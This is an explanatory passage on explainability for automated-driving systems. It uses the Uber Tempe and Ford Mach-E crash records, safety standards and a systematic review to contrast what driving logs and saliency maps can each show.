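The SUV could have stopped in time if it had started braking 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 metres per second. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, the SUV needed about 42 metres to stop. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when only about 22 metres remained.

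The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The human operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The system logged no sensor or system failures during the trip.

A saliency map of the camera images might have been bright on the woman for the whole five seconds. That would have fairly represented what the cameras contributed, but an engineer who saw only the map would probably have concluded that the system was responding to her properly. The map would not have shown the discarded history or the one-second delay, because both came from rules that the software applied after detecting her.

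### Two Ford crashes

Cars on sale may record much less than Uber's test vehicle did. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two nighttime crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was steering itself and controlling its own speed when it hit a stationary car at more than 70 miles per hour.

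In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have saved the camera and radar detections saved nothing about the collision. Ford suggested that the module might have lost power. In Philadelphia, the module saved five readings per second for the last two seconds, but only for the lead vehicle, the one ahead in the same lane:

| Seconds before impact | Position of lead vehicle | Type | Confidence |
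|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71 m ahead, 4.65 m to the right | Moving | 0 |
| 1.8 | 71 m ahead, 5.05 m to the right | Moving | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle | – | – |
| 0.4 | 15 m ahead | Stationary | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8 m ahead | Stationary | 0 |

Confidence ran from 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking required a 5. The car never braked.

The first two readings must have come from a moving vehicle, not the stopped car, which was about 64 metres ahead at the time. The module recorded a time to collision of 7.3 seconds, but at 71 miles per hour, or 31.8 metres per second, the Ford would have reached a stationary car 71 metres away in 2.2 seconds. The detected vehicle must therefore have been travelling at about 49 miles per hour. The NTSB concluded from tyre marks and a driver's statement that it was probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones.

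Default values in logs can also mislead readers. When there was no lead vehicle, the module still recorded the type as "moving" by default, so someone who didn't know this might think the system was tracking a moving car until half a second before the crash.

The module also saved one small camera image per second. The image from one second before impact shows the stopped car about 30 metres away, with what appears to be a person beside it. The log contains no lead vehicle at that moment. Both records are needed to show that the stopped car was in the camera's view but the system had not yet registered it as the vehicle ahead.

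Even a confident detection might not have made the cruise control slow down. Ford designed it so that, above 65 miles per hour, it ignored vehicles the sensors had never registered as moving, because at high speed the system could mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake for no reason. Emergency braking was a separate system without that speed limit. A saliency map that highlighted the stopped car would not have shown the cruise control's rule.

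The driver-monitoring records show a similar problem with gaze, which gaze maps share. In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver's gaze on the windscreen for the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence, but an image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone in her line of sight to the road. In San Antonio, the driver looked ahead for at most 0.4 of the last five seconds, and the system still rated him attentive.

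### What logs and saliency maps can each show

| Question | Log of detections and commands | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| When did the system register the object? | Yes, if the log goes back far enough | No |
| How did it classify the object and predict its path? | Yes | No |
| Did a later rule delay or prevent braking? | Often | No |
| Which parts of the input led to the classification? | No | Suggests candidates |
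| Would the output have changed if the object had been elsewhere? | No | No |

The last question requires running the model again on a changed scene.

The Tempe log doesn't record why the system classified the lidar data as "vehicle" at one moment and "other" at the next. A saliency map might have helped to find the reason. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a systematic review by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), describes a method by Schinagl and colleagues that systematically removes lidar points and records how a detector's output changes. An engineer could apply it to each moment when the classification switched. If removing the points from the bicycle's frame stopped the switching, the engineer would know that the frame was causing it.

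Such an analysis needs the original sensor data and the exact version of the software. The images saved in the Ford's module were only 120 by 160 pixels and one second apart. If the driving system normally processed sharper images, it might respond differently to the saved ones, and a saliency map computed from them would describe that response rather than the original one.

An end-to-end network like PilotNet doesn't classify objects, so it has no classifications to log. Saliency maps are most tempting for such a network, but some developers have instead trained end-to-end models to output extra information, such as an overhead map of the road and surrounding vehicles. This information is easy to log and to check against the real scene. But Kuznietsov and colleagues caution that these outputs cannot directly explain the network's decisions. A model could mark a pedestrian correctly and still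 plan a path that hits them.

### What standards ask for

US federal rules require a car's airbag module to record basic crash data, but not what its driver-assistance systems detected. The NTSB has recommended that regulators require new cars with partial automation to record data such as driver alerts, system faults and whether the system was available and engaged. Such records would help investigators establish what happened, but would not explain why a network made a decision.

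International safety standards deal with the design of the car before any crash. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, no standard explicitly addressed data-driven AI in automated driving at the time of their review. They discuss three documents:

- ISO 26262, on functional safety, was not written with systems that learn from data in mind.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from the limitations of a system's intended function. It asks for a quantitative acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard, but doesn't define these for AI.
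- ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, was still in development, and its scope was unclear.

So at that time, none of these standards set out conditions for accepting a saliency map as evidence.

The Tempe crash is a good example of the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers, because the system had reported no failures and the danger came from its design. The standard's demand for numbers also shows how little a saliency map could contribute by itself. Suppose a developer has to show that a detector misses fewer than one in 10,000 nearby pedestrians. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of getting through 30,000 independent test cases without a miss would be

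$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{30{,}000}\approx0.05$$

The developer would therefore need about 30,000 cases without a miss to support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. Five hundred saliency maps that highlight every pedestrian can't replace that test, because they don't measure how often the detector fails. The maps could still help the developer choose which situations to test.

Kuznietsov and colleagues also compare two sets of AI principles that are not specific to cars, the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines and a 2023 framework from the US standards agency NIST. Both include transparency and accountability, and NIST adds that AI should be explainable and interpretable.

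The review calls a system explainable if it gives an explanation with its output, even if the explanation doesn't reflect what caused that output. It calls a system traceable if an outside auditor can follow the whole chain of causes from input to output. Adding a saliency map to a neural network can make the network explainable in this sense, but not traceable. A regulation that required only an explanation would therefore be much easier to satisfy than one that required traceability.

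### Heat maps in safety arguments

A safety argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three databases in September 2023 and selected 84 publications on explanation methods for safe or trustworthy driving. The largest group, about 35 papers, covers saliency maps (also called heat maps), attention and other information that a model produces alongside its decisions.

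The best uses of heat maps in the review produce something testable. Nowak and colleagues used them to find false detections in a network that locates charging stations for electric buses, and then to create additional training data that made the network more robust. Kang and colleagues analysed a series of attention maps from a collision-prediction network to extract accident scenarios for safety assessment. In both cases, a misleading map would waste some effort, but the safety claim could rest on how the system performed afterwards.

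Hacker and colleagues gave heat maps a more direct role, in a monitor for traffic-sign recognition. The monitor covers parts of the image in turn and measures how the network's output changes, which produces a heat map. It then compares this map with a stored one for the same type of sign, using the Euclidean distance:

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_i(m_i-r_i)^2}$$

Here m is the new map and r is the stored one. Suppose a sign has four regions and the stored map is (0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1), with the high scores on the digits of a speed limit. A new map of (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1) is at a distance of 0.14 from the stored one, so the monitor would accept it. If a sticker shifts the network's response to one corner and the map becomes (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), the distance is 1.27 and the monitor could raise an alarm.

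This design has an advantage over monitors that use VisualBackProp or attention because covering part of the image directly tests how that part affects the output. But like the monitors described earlier, it treats whatever the network already relies on as normal, even if that is the pole holding up the sign.

In their review, Kuznietsov and colleagues are fairly negative about heat maps overall. They write that heat maps can be "fragile and unreliable" and that it is difficult to tell whether they are correct, and they warn that attention weights can mislead people about how far to rely on a system. They conclude that explanations computed after the fact are useful but not sufficient for regulations and courts. This is their reading of the technical evidence, since they don't cite a court that has rejected a heat map, but it fits the evidence from randomisation tests and scene interventions.

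The review also found that researchers had usually evaluated these explanations only superficially. It lists no user studies for the largest group, though it mentions one human evaluation in which people found explanations based on whole objects more persuasive than those based on pixels. That evaluation measured how plausible the explanations seemed to people, not how faithfully they reflected the model's reasoning.

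Kuznietsov and colleagues propose SafeX, a framework that combines several methods so that one can catch what another misses. One version pairs a heat map for the camera network with a separate monitor that checks its pedestrian detections, and adds a decision tree to check the planned path. They have not tested SafeX as a whole, and its value would depend on how independent the methods are. If a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and an independent check misses 10 per cent, both miss only 0.1 per cent. If the check is instead a heat map from the same detector, and the map is dark wherever the detector misses someone, the combination still misses 1 per cent.
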